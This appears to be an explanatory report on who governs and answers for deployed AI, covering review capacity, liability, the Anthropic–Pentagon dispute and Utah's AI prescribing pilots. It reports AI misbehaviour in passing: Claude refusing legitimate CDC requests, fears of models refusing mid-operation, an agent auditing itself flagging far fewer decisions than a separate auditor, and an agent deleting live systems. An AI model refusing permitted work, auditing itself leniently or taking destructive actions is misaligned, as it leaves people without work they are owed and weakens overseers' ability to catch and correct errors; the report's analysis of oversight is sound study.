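# Who decides where AI systems may act, and who answers for what they do

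## How a model's output becomes an action that someone answers for

Companies, hospitals and public offices use AI models for work that ends in a decision about somebody, such as whether an insurer pays a claim or a shop refunds a customer. The model produces an *output*, which may be a text, a score or a proposed command. Harm occurs only when a person or a piece of software uses that output to take an *action*, which is a change in the world such as a denied claim, a payment or a deleted file. Oversight of AI in use is mostly about how outputs become actions and who has to answer when an action is wrong.

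Engineers test models before release, but no test covers every request a model will later receive, and a company that buys access to a model usually cannot inspect how it works. Most practical control therefore comes from outside the model, through rules on where people may use the system, technical limits on what it can access or change, and laws on who pays when it does damage.

### One refund, from draft to refusal

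In an invented example, a customer of a British online shop bought a coat on 20 November and asks for her money back on 4 January, 45 days later. The shop normally accepts returns for 30 days, but its terms extend the period to the end of January for anything bought in the run-up to Christmas. A language model processes her message and the order record and drafts a polite refusal that cites the 30-day limit. The draft is wrong because the extension covers her coat. This is an ordinary mistake, and *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), includes nearly the same one among its examples.

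The *developer*, the organisation that makes the model or the product built on it, had the earliest chance to prevent this refusal. It could have tested the product on shops with seasonal terms, or built it so that a member of staff must click to send each refusal. But the developer has never seen this shop's terms. The *deployer* is the shop itself, which knows its terms and connected the system to its own orders, mailbox and payments. Somebody there either loaded the Christmas terms or forgot to. The reviewer, an employee, can compare the draft with the order before the customer reads it. That helps only if the reviewer has the time, knows the terms and has the authority to overrule the draft. The user, here the customer, can object once the refusal has arrived if she has read the terms, but many customers will not have read them.

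There may be no reviewer when the AI system is an *agent*, which chooses and carries out a series of steps with software tools to reach a goal it was given. A refund agent could look up the order, apply the policy, send the email and close the case in a few seconds. The steps between one human check and the next are called an *action sequence*. If that sequence runs from the customer's message to the closed case, the customer is the first person to see the decision.

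The CMA tells businesses that, under British consumer law, they are responsible to customers for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the people affected. How the shop and its supplier divide the loss is a separate question, as is whether the firm blames the employee who clicked "approve".

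### Rules of use, technical limits and liability

A *deployment rule* is a law, licence, contract term or policy that governs what people may use a system for and in what settings. The shop's policy might let the model draft any reply but allow only staff to refuse to take back faulty goods. Such a rule can depend on purpose and circumstance, which software often cannot detect, and it can exclude a whole use before anyone builds a system for it. But it cannot block an action by itself. If an employee switches on automatic sending in a busy week, the model can email a refusal despite the policy.

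A *permission boundary* is a technical limit on what a system can reach or do, enforced by other software regardless of the model's output. It often works by withholding a *credential*, a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system. Without a credential for the mail server, the model can draft a refusal email but cannot send it.

Boundaries can also depend on the facts of a case. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a design in which an agent can plan freely but has no authority to carry out certain high-risk actions. The agent declares the action it intends and receives an identifier for it. It then collects signed statements from independent sources, each tied to that identifier and each with an expiry time, and sends them to a central program that checks the signatures and applies a fixed policy. The action goes ahead only if the policy permits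 it. For the coat, the order system would sign the date of purchase, the shop's terms database would sign the returns period for that date, and the policy would block the refusal. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that the program can verify that a source signed a statement but not that the statement is true. If the terms database lacked the Christmas extension, the program would allow the refusal. Gathering the evidence also takes time and engineering, which may not be worthwhile for a coat.

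*Liability*, the legal duty to compensate for harm, applies after the harm has happened. It can get the customer's money back, which neither a rule of use nor a technical limit does, and it can cover mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule against. It helps prevent harm only through incentives. A shop that expects to pay for wrongful refusals has a reason to prevent them, and can choose the cheapest way to do so.

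Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that decide the choice between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for all of it, whether they might never face a suit, and what each system costs to run. At the refund desk, the shop knows far more than any regulator about its own returns, which favours liability, but customers rarely sue over a coat, so the threat of a suit deters little. For an agent that could do damage far beyond its owner's assets, the owner's inability to pay is the bigger worry. In a companion model, Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. The regulation in these papers corresponds to a legal deployment rule.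 A permission boundary that a firm builds for itself is better seen as one of the precautions that both regulation and the fear of liability encourage.

### Approving, supervising, auditing

*Human review* is a person's examination of an output or action, before or after it takes effect. The timing determines what the reviewer can still prevent. If a person must approve each action first, the system can't send a refusal until someone releases it. Reviewers can then, in principle, catch every error, but the system can work only as fast as they do.

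Under supervision, the system acts on its own while somebody watches and can stop it. This suits actions that are slow or easy to undo, and it fails if the person notices a problem too late. Users of coding agents seem to move towards it as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a report on a study by the AI developer Anthropic, describes experienced users who stop approving each step and let the agent run, but interrupt it more often when something looks unusual. The longest sessions lasted more than forty minutes. The more frequent interruptions suggest that these users are still paying attention, though the count doesn't measure how many errors they miss.

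Audit comes later still, when a reviewer samples finished cases from the *audit log*, the record of what a system did, with what permission and on whose instruction. The customers in the sample have already been refused, but the shop learns its error rate and can reopen cases and fix the instructions that caused the trouble. The CMA asks businesses to keep a human in the loop, but its refund example is closer to audit than to approval. In that example, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews the exchanges, and the business quickly corrects the agent when a pattern of mistakes appears.

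These forms combine. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, IMDA, in its 2026 framework for AI agents, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, together with regular audits of the human oversight itself. Its reason for auditing the overseers is *automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion when their own evidence should make them doubt it. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the government's announcement, ties the tendency to a system's good record: people over-trust what has worked reliably before. That is awkward for anyone who relies on approval. A reviewer who has just passed three hundred correct drafts has sensible grounds for expecting the next one to be correct too, and so a better model can make for a worse check. (Experiments on reviewers, which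 come up later with the European law on oversight, test how far this goes.)

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the shop is large and its model drafts 10,000 replies a day. To check a draft properly, a reviewer has to open the order, find the terms that applied and read what the customer wrote, which might take five minutes. Checking every draft would then take about 833 hours a day, or about 104 reviewers each working eight hours without a break. Ten reviewers would have 80 hours between them, or about 29 seconds per draft.

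Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the general condition as

$$V \times L \le C,$$

where *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* the reviewer time that each needs at the required depth, and *C* the reviewer time available. Naito offers this as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but as bookkeeping it is hard to escape. A shop on the wrong side of it can hire, hurry, sample or let the work pile up.

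Hiring costs 94 more salaries, and 104 reviewers turn out to be too few. Requests arrive unevenly and some take longer than others, so a team with no slack falls behind and never catches up. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result of queueing theory to this kind of work. The average wait before anyone picks up a task is

$$W_q = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+c^2}{2}\cdot\frac{m}{C}.$$

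Here *ρ* is the share of the team's capacity that incoming work uses up, *c* measures how much the human time per task varies, *m* is its average, and *C* is the team's capacity in hours of attention per hour of clock time. The first factor is the dangerous one because it rises steeply as the team gets busier. With 130 reviewers, the team is busy 80% of the time and the factor is about 4. With 110, it is busy 95% of the time and the factor is about 18. At 100%, the wait grows without limit.

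Growth in the load makes hiring an even weaker remedy. Naito shows that a load that grows exponentially will always eventually exceed capacity that grows linearly. If the load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the staff delays that point by 2.6 years. The argument concerns fields where anybody can submit material, such as patent applications, court filings and papers for peer review. Refund requests roughly follow sales, so a shop's hiring might keep pace, at least until customers start sending machine-written claims in bulk.

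Hurried reviewers make more mistakes, and they tend to err by letting wrong drafts stand. In 29 seconds a reviewer can read the draft but hardly has time to open the order, and the draft refusing a refund for the coat looks correct because the 30-day limit it cites is real. Naito points to similar evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. The promoted examiners search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are less often valid. Bartolucci and Vivo's model gives a similar result without assuming that reviewers are lazy. When a queue is long, time spent on one draft delays all the others, so a rational reviewer checks fewer drafts and checks them less thoroughly.

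With sampling, ten reviewers can still spend five minutes on each draft they check, but they can check only 960 a day, just under a tenth of the total. If 2% of all drafts are wrong, that is 200 a day, and a random sample would contain about 19 of them. The other 181 would go out. A shop can do better by choosing which drafts to check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and sending people those that are high-impact, irreversible, novel or low in confidence. If such a filter picked out 1,000 drafts a day, the ten reviewers would have nearly five minutes for each. But the filter would probably miss the coat case, because a late return looks routine.

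Letting the queue grow makes customers wait. The shop ends its first day with 9,040 unread drafts, more than nine days' work for its ten reviewers, and its fifth day with 45,200, or 47 days' work. No business would tolerate this for long, so in practice a growing queue turns into one of the other three options, often without anyone deciding which.

Errors that reviewers miss also take time to fix later. Bartolucci and Vivo count the human time for an AI-drafted task as the review plus any later repair, and the repairs can take far more time than the AI saves. If one reply in a hundred led to a dispute that took an hour to settle, the shop would need 100 hours a day for disputes, which is more than the total working hours of its ten reviewers.

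A simulation in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) gives some support to having a second model do the checking. An agent that audited its own decisions flagged well under 1% of them, while a separate auditing agent flagged between 7% and 62% of the same class of decisions, depending on the policy at issue. A flag is not a confirmed error. When the load rose, the separate auditor reached far fewer cases, although its judgement on those barely changed. A system in that state can look from outside as if it is working. Human reviewers under the same pressure would probably judge cases less well, as well as reaching fewer of them.

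Having a second model approve a change also leaves open who answers for it. When a colleague signs off on a change, others can question or discipline them, and they may also have professional and legal duties. Dykstra (2026) observes in *Accountable partial understanding* that an agent's approval makes no one responsible unless people have designed the surrounding system to assign responsibility.

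A firm can at least check whether its reviewers are keeping up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking, among other things, how long items have been in the queue, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the system. It also recommends planting known errors among the drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch. This test is more useful than the other measures, because a low rate of overruling could equally mean that the model is excellent or that the reviewers are inattentive. If reviewers have more work than they can handle, the firm should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add people.

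### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Suppose the reviewer with 29 seconds approves the refusal to refund the coat. The shop owes the customer the money, but it is less clear whether anybody deserves blame.

Perhaps nobody answers for some of what a learning machine does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An ordinary machine has a manual that specifies what it will do. An operator who follows the manual is responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from it. This arrangement fails when the machine learns. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted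 this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use, and neither the passengers nor the building's owner had any control over it. The *responsibility gap* consists of such cases, where no one controls the machine enough to be blamed fairly.

Part of this argument does not apply to a language model whose internal settings stay fixed after training. The other part still does: a neural network's behaviour is not written down anywhere its makers could read it, so they have to infer it from tests. Matthias also does not think that a human checker closes the gap. He writes in a footnote that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. The case of the 104 reviewers partly supports him, because a shop that hired them would save only the difference between writing a reply and checking one.

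The main reply is that somebody chose to use the system. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, compares the deployer to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control at the moment of the crash but is still responsible, because they knew of the risk, were able to weigh it and drove anyway. A paper from the Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) makes the same argument about autonomous weapons. It holds that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, to be unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does, even if there is a gap in the law. Medsker and Virmani (2026) make the point about software agents in *The accountability vacuum*. When an agent deletes a company's live systems, people have defined its permissions, designed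 its training and authorised its use.

This seems right for the refund. Anyone who lets a model draft thousands of replies a day can foresee that some will misstate the terms. The remaining difficulty is mostly the *problem of many hands*. The developer, the employee who forgot the Christmas terms and the manager who hired ten reviewers all contributed, so there are people to blame, but it is hard to apportion the blame among them. The *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* chapter itself limits this reply to foreseeable harms. Where nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, a gap may remain.

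The wrong person can also be blamed. For a self-driving car, the chapter's most obvious culprit is the occupant, who has much less control over the car's behaviour than the company that built it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people in that position come to be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

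Elish's main cases are accidents. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft had to fly this one by hand. It crashed within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board. American headlines focused on the pilots' errors. The articles mentioned only further down that Airbus knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish criticizes the design for leaving the pilots a job people do badly, taking over at the last moment from a machine that almost always works, though she does not claim that they flew well.

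The article opens with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software had misclassified the woman, and the Volvo's own safety features, which might have braked, were off while Uber's system was driving. There were also questions about whether the safety driver had been looking at a phone. The following year, Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that a prosecutor had cleared the company of criminal liability. The driver was charged with negligent homicide and, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023), pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The theory would predict this division of blame, but one case proves little, since the driver may well have been at fault.

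Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not about legal liability. She gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. This computerised radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The machine had indicated to its operators that it had not delivered a dose when it had, and months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software before the press took up the story. The refund reviewer is more exposed to blame than those operators were. The reviewer could have opened the order record with one click, and the audit log shows the reviewer's name beside the approval but not the name of the manager who decided that ten people were enough.

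## Anthropic and the Pentagon: whether the maker or the customer sets the limits of use

The shop in the refund example wrote its own rules for its model, and its supplier had no reason to object. Developers write deployment rules too, usually as a usage policy that customers accept when they buy access. In early 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, clashed over its policy with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for anything lawful. When Anthropic refused to drop these limits, the Pentagon declared the company a security risk. Two federal courts have since ruled on that decision, one in favor of each side.

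### From a contract term to a blacklist

The fullest account of the facts is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin treated nearly all of them as undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 Claude Gov's terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The two prohibitions applied throughout, but the Pentagon still gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a two-year agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million.

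The dispute began that autumn, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also thought AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

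On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. The order extended to all suppliers a demand previously made of one. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic until five o'clock on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later remarked that these threats were inconsistent, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

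The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He did not sign formal determinations, made under two statutes, until 3 March, and Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. That same morning Michael had emailed Amodei new contract language, saying "we are very close here". A day or two later (Lin gives 5 March and the appeals court 6 March), the Pentagon's chief information officer told its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

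### Two statutes, two rulings

The first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from a 2010 effort to protect military networks from attack through their suppliers. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise "subvert" it. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from a 2018 law on government-wide procurement. Its definition of the risk covers acts by "any person", and its list of those acts ends with the looser phrase "otherwise manipulate". Under both statutes, the Secretary must find that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

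Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a decision under the 2018 law, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit declined to do so on 8 April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning that financial harm to one company weighed less than having judges manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

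Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, and Anthropic won on nearly everything. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, so a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon has installed, or see what users type into it. The government did not contest this, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic with future versions. Lin also found no sign that Hegseth had considered a less intrusive measure when he asserted that none would work, although he could simply have stopped buying from Anthropic.

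On free speech, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic dealt with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because nobody at the Pentagon had called the restrictions a security risk in the two years they had been in place. She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

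The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, starts from the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. He writes that these had stopped the model more than once from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

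Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read "manipulate" to require no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority did not consider Anthropic's lack of a remote switch decisive, since the company shapes each new version in training and the military cannot keep using an old version forever. It also held that Hegseth could choose a clean break over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy about AI safety, but held that the company was excluded because it refused an essential contract term. It found that any failure to give earlier notice did no harm, because Anthropic later saw the evidence, replied to it and still lost.

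Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, she interprets "manipulate" by the terms near it in the statute, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concludes that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She adds that the company that replaces Anthropic would have to accept whatever the Secretary demanded or risk the same label.

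The rulings on the two statutes are formally compatible. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, whose wording is narrower than the 2018 law's. Henderson's reading of the 2018 law seems more natural to me only if we interpret "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it. Judges often read lists that way but do not have to.

 

The free-speech findings are harder to reconcile. Anthropic's refusal and its public criticism came in the same statement, so the timing of the government's response cannot show which of them provoked it. In support of the majority's view, the Pentagon had tolerated Amodei's advocacy for years and acted only after the company rejected its terms. Against it, government lawyers argued in August's case that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, which implies that signing would not have removed the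 supposed risk. The two courts were also reviewing different measures. Retaliation convincingly explains a ban on all commercial dealings, which does nothing for the safety of military software, but it less clearly explains keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems.

Commentators have mostly attacked the appeals ruling for its breadth. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply chain risk.

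For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, and it covers the Pentagon and contractors doing its work. Lin's ruling struck down the designation under the older law and, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports, blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the panel gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending in the second half of November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. In California,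 the government appealed against Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government can contest her August judgment separately.

### Four places to put a limit

The lawsuits tend to run together several kinds of limit that work differently and that different people control.

Anthropic's two prohibitions were only contract terms. Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the military used Claude. To respond to a breach, Anthropic would first have had to learn of it, which is unlikely on a classified network, and then sue or stop supplying new models. The two parties can change a contract term in days if they agree, and they were still exchanging drafts on 4 March, but neither can change it alone before the contract ends.

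A model may also refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. Such a refusal is less dependable than a permission boundary because it is itself an output of the model. The model may carry out a task its developer meant to exclude, or refuse a legitimate one. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some legitimate prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this, and nobody suggested malice.

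Only the developer can change what it has trained into a model, and on the Pentagon's systems it does so by training a replacement. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers then test the new model and decide when to install it. This arrangement addresses the fear that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during a battle, because the company cannot access the installed copy. It also means that nobody can quickly fix an unwanted refusal during a battle. If Anthropic had signed an "any lawful use" clause, the model's trained refusals would have remained, and the Pentagon would still have had to test for them.

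Procurement power was the fastest of the four to use. Hegseth went from a threat to a formal designation in a week, without needing consent from anyone outside the executive branch. Undoing the decision is much slower. He rejected Anthropic's request for reconsideration on 3 June, and the courts took about six months to rule. The designation also restricts more than a contract term or a refusal to buy would, because it stops other contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Anthropic estimated that the measures as first announced would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

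Legislation is the only one of the four that could bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers at once, but Congress usually takes years to pass it. In medicine, a regulator can license a system for one narrow use, as Utah does with AI that prescribes drugs, but no outside regulator licenses military AI this way. Any use that Congress leaves unrestricted falls within "any lawful use". Much therefore depends on what the existing rules require of the people who operate weapons.

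### What the rules require of a human being

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012 and was in its January 2023 version when the dispute began. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it allows such weapons subject to testing and legal review. A person therefore does not have to approve every strike, though people often read the directive that way. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some are exempt, including certain defensive systems under human supervision, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior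 approval in cases of urgent military need.

A weapon could therefore comply with the directive even though Anthropic's terms forbade it. The directive is also the Pentagon's own policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, Congress required the Secretary to notify its defence committees within 30 days of any change, but it did not require its own approval beforehand.

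Military leaders have described their practice in stronger terms than the directive uses. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that American forces were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. If that was true of all operations at the time, Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare barely restricted the military. But a commander's statement does not bind his successor, and this one does not show how much judgement goes into each decision. An officer who has to approve targets faster than anyone can check them is in the same position as the refund reviewer with 29 seconds per draft, but the officer's mistakes have far worse consequences.

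### The case for each side

The government's first argument is about who should command the armed forces. Voters elect the President and Congress and can remove them, but they have no such control over a software company's management. If every supplier could attach its own conditions, a commander would have to know them all and interpret them under pressure. Even the terms are unclear, including where "mass" surveillance begins and how much human involvement stops a weapon from being "autonomous". Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception.

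The other part of the government's case is that a model might refuse when lives depend on it. The majority wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, as quoted by Reuters. Testing reduces this risk but cannot remove it. A supplier with strong views about particular military uses might also train those views into its next model, and the customer might not notice.

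These are good reasons for the Pentagon to insist on its clause and to buy elsewhere if a supplier won't sign. Lin accepted that it could do so, and Hegseth himself told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. These reasons support the designation less well. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing in May. That is true of every large language model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than the others. The Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart, but a Secretary can come to distrust any supplier that refuses the Pentagon's terms.

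Anthropic's case starts from a seller's freedom to decline a sale. Amodei wrote in his February statement that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in one operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. He argued that Claude was not fit for two uses. A developer is well placed to judge that, because it has seen more of the model's failures than any customer has. In Shavell's terms, the better-informed party set the limit, at least on reliability, though the Pentagon knows more about what its operations demand.

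The surveillance term needs a different defence, because Anthropic was partly worried that Claude would work too well. If the law does not yet address what AI can do with Americans' data, a promise to stay within the law gives them little protection. Anthropic also stated its limits openly and in advance, so the Pentagon could plan around them. A customer cannot plan around a hidden defect, which is the danger Congress had in mind in 2010.

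A single supplier's refusal, though, is a weak way to prevent autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". Company policy is also easy to change, and the public has no vote on it. In its negotiation with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and held on to two. Its terms governed only the Pentagon's use of Claude, which the Pentagon had given itself 180 days to replace.

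## Utah's pilots of AI that prescribes medicine

Medicine, unlike military AI, has outside regulators. Each American state licenses its own doctors, and prescribing without a licence is illegal, which would seem to rule out prescriptions issued by software alone. Utah is testing them anyway by promising not to enforce certain rules against companies that follow a plan the state has accepted. Doctronic's AI has handled renewals of existing prescriptions since January 2026, and Nolla Health's AI began writing new prescriptions for acne on 5 October. In both pilots, a doctor checks every case at first and a smaller share as cases accumulate, so the pilots rely heavily on a run of good cases to justify less checking.

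### A promise not to enforce

The Utah legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the field. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. Utah calls the result a *regulatory mitigation agreement*. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* explains that these agreements can also cover restitution to users, fines and time to correct a violation. The state had earlier made agreements for a teenage mental health app and a dental diagnosis tool.

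This is a deployment rule written for a single product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lists the rules that the Division will not enforce, mainly the ban on unlicensed practice, some duties of telehealth providers and some rules on professional conduct. All other law still applies, and harmed patients keep every right to sue. The agreement runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. The pilot was still running in November 2026, so the Office has presumably granted the extension. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, which is a simpler exit than the Pentagon and Anthropic had. The company's protection stops as soon as the agreement ends.

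A state cannot suspend federal law, though. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that federal law does not technically let AI programs handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilots depend on the agency not intervening, which Utah cannot guarantee.

### Doctronic's renewals

A patient proves her identity online, photographs the label of her current medicine and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. The software checks that the name on the label matches hers and looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it can extend the prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment. A renewal costs $4, while a video visit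 with one of Doctronic's doctors costs $39.

The permitted list has about 190 drugs and no controlled substances. It includes melatonin and vitamin C, but also two drugs where a mistake can be fatal: apixaban, a blood thinner that prevents strokes, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

The software must pass a case to a Utah-licensed doctor if the records show a different dose, the patient's information conflicts, or the case falls outside its guidelines. Most of these triggers work only if the software detects the problem. The patient and the pharmacist can also call in a doctor, and every renewal reaches the pharmacy labeled as coming from an AI system.

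The agreement allows Doctronic to "authorize the renewal" with its AI, yet it also provides for a clinician who is the "named prescriber". The Division promises not to discipline that clinician for relying on the software, provided the clinician serves only in name and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This removes one way the clinician could end up in Elish's moral crumple zone. A doctor who examines a renewal does more than serve in name, so the promise may not cover them.

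The agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate "financial resources" but does not require insurance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considers insurance earlier, when companies apply. Its application form, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, gives liability insurance as an example of the resources an applicant should describe. Under the Office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants also submit their insurance policy, along with a version of the product for officials to attack in tests.

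Doctronic must send the Office a monthly report on how many renewals the software accepted and refused, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor and the software agreed. The company must also pass on complaints and any harm to patients that it learns of, and supply excerpts from a random sample of cases. A final report is due within 30 days of the end of the pilot.

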